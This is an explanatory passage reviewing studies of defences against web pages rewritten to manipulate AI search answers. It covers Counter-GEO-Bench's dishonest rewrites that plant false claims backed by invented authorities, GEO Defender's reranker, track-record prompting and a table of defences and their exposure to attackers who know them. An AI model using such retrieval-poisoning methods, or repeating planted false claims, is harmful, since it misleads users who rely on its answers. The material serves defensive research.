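Two studies from September 2026 tested defences against pages rewritten to influence AI search. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) started with 247 questions, each with five web pages. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an honest and a dishonest version of one page. The honest version had a clearer structure and a more authoritative tone but kept the facts. The dishonest version also added a false claim supported by invented authorities and studies.

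Three open-weight models then answered the questions. An answer scored 1 if it stated the false claim as fact, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. Without a defence, the average attack score was 55.7%. Two general safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, lowered it only to 54.0% and 52.5%. They detect harmful or prohibited content, which a fluent page about an ordinary subject doesn't contain. A third tool checked whether the answer agreed with the retrieved pages, but this check is little help when one of those pages contains the false claim. It rejected 98.4% of Llama 4 Scout's answers even when no page had been altered.

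Zheng and colleagues also trained a small detector, C-GEO Guard, to recognise passages that resemble dishonest rewrites. The detector reduced the attack score to 29.2%. It removed 10.3% of passages in the dishonest condition, 2.3% when all pages were original and 2.2% when one had been rewritten honestly. Answers to questions without an attack were about as accurate as before.

The detector was less effective against text that differed from its training examples. When GPT-5.5 wrote the false pages from independently written instructions, the detector reduced the attack score only from 50.6% to 34.4%. When GPT-5.5 used the original instructions, the score fell further, from 55.7% to 22.1%, but accuracy with honestly rewritten pages dropped from 86.8% to 82.6%.

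Zheng and colleagues also warn that a filter can help an attacker by removing honest passages that contradict the false claim. With Granite Guardian, Llama 4 Scout's answers got worse on 74 questions and better on 57. But the filter removed only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages in this condition, so filtering can't explain most of those changes. Random variation in the answers or their scores is a more likely cause.

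The other study, *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), defines an attack differently, as rewriting a page so that it keeps its original facts but is used as a source in the answer. Each of the 616 test cases has one rewritten page among ten, and together the cases cover seven rewriting methods.

Their defence, GEO Defender, has two parts. A reranker learns to rank the original page and another relevant, honest page above the rewritten one. The model also receives written guidance on judging sources. Another model builds up this guidance by comparing successful and failed defences. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the use of unaltered pages with their use without an attack.

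| Defence | Attack success | Use of unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The fixed warning again did little to stop attacks, and it made models use unaltered pages less. The detailed guidance worked much better. On GPT-5.5 without the reranker, it reduced attack success from 45.5% to 10.4%, though use of unaltered pages also fell, from 89.7% to 78.0%. The reranker alone reduced attack success to 10.1% and raised use of unaltered pages to 98.8%.

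GEO Defender's 6.2% does not show that it is better than C-GEO Guard, because the studies differ on which pages deserve protection. Rewording a page to make it clearer, without changing its facts, is legitimate in Counter-GEO-Bench but an attack in the study by Li and colleagues. The latter study's figures for honest evidence count only unaltered pages, so they leave out the harm to honest publishers who have improved their wording. A search company would have to decide whether it objects to optimisation itself or only to false claims.

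### Showing the model a track record

A developer can also put a source's past results directly in the model's input. Guan (2026) tested this in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* with a log of two invented villagers' forecasts of a river's level over 20 weeks. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, given which villager endorsed them.

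The six models rated a new river forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points higher on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. Under the simple accuracy rule used earlier for a site that builds a good record, the two records imply accuracies of about 86% and 50%, so a difference of about 36 points would be reasonable if the forecast started at even odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B came close to this, while the other four gave the record too little weight. Even GPT-5, which had almost no source discernment in Learn2Discern, showed a difference of 19.3 points. It may help that the model can read the record instead of recalling what it learned about a site.

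Five models also applied the record to questions it hardly covered. They gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more on hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens were causing a recurring fever. On spiritual causes, such as spirits from a burial ground, the difference was less than 6 points. The spiritual claims started near zero, which left little room for a difference, but the gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in four of the five models when Guan had them answer as residents of a village that believes in spirits.

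A developer who supplies track records should therefore show a separate one for each subject, for the same reason that truth-discovery methods benefit from separate scores. How a source explains its success also affects how much models trust it. With the same record, all six models favoured the better forecaster less on natural causes when that villager credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post.

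### Assumptions, costs and informed attackers

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers learn how it works. The table compares the defences by whether they still work against such attackers, what they assume, and their drawbacks.

| Defence | Main assumption | Added cost | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the source first | The model knows the site | A longer answer | Not tested |
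| Countering an assumption | The developer knows the model's bias | A sentence in the prompt | Not tested |
| Training against repetition | Repeated text is easy to recognise | Further training | Not tested |
| RobustRAG | Honest answers have a large enough lead | An answer for each page or group | Covered by proof |
| ReliabilityRAG | Few bad pages and a good contradiction checker | An answer per page and many comparisons | Covered by proof while those assumptions hold |
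| C-GEO Guard | New attacks resemble the training examples | A small detector | Not tested |
| GEO Defender | New rewrites resemble known ones | A trained reranker and a longer prompt | Four unfamiliar methods, none designed to evade it |
| Supplied track record | The record is genuine and relevant | Collecting and checking past claims | Not tested |

A developer could combine a detector with voting, since each addresses a weakness in the other. Suppose an attacker supplies six of ten pages, and the four honest pages agree. Voting alone gives the attacker's answer. If a detector first removes four of the attacker's pages and one honest page, the honest answer wins by three votes to two. But an attacker with access to the detector could keep rewriting pages until they passed. Zheng and colleagues have released C-GEO Guard's weights to users who agree to use them for defensive research, so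 outsiders can now test how easily attackers could evade it.
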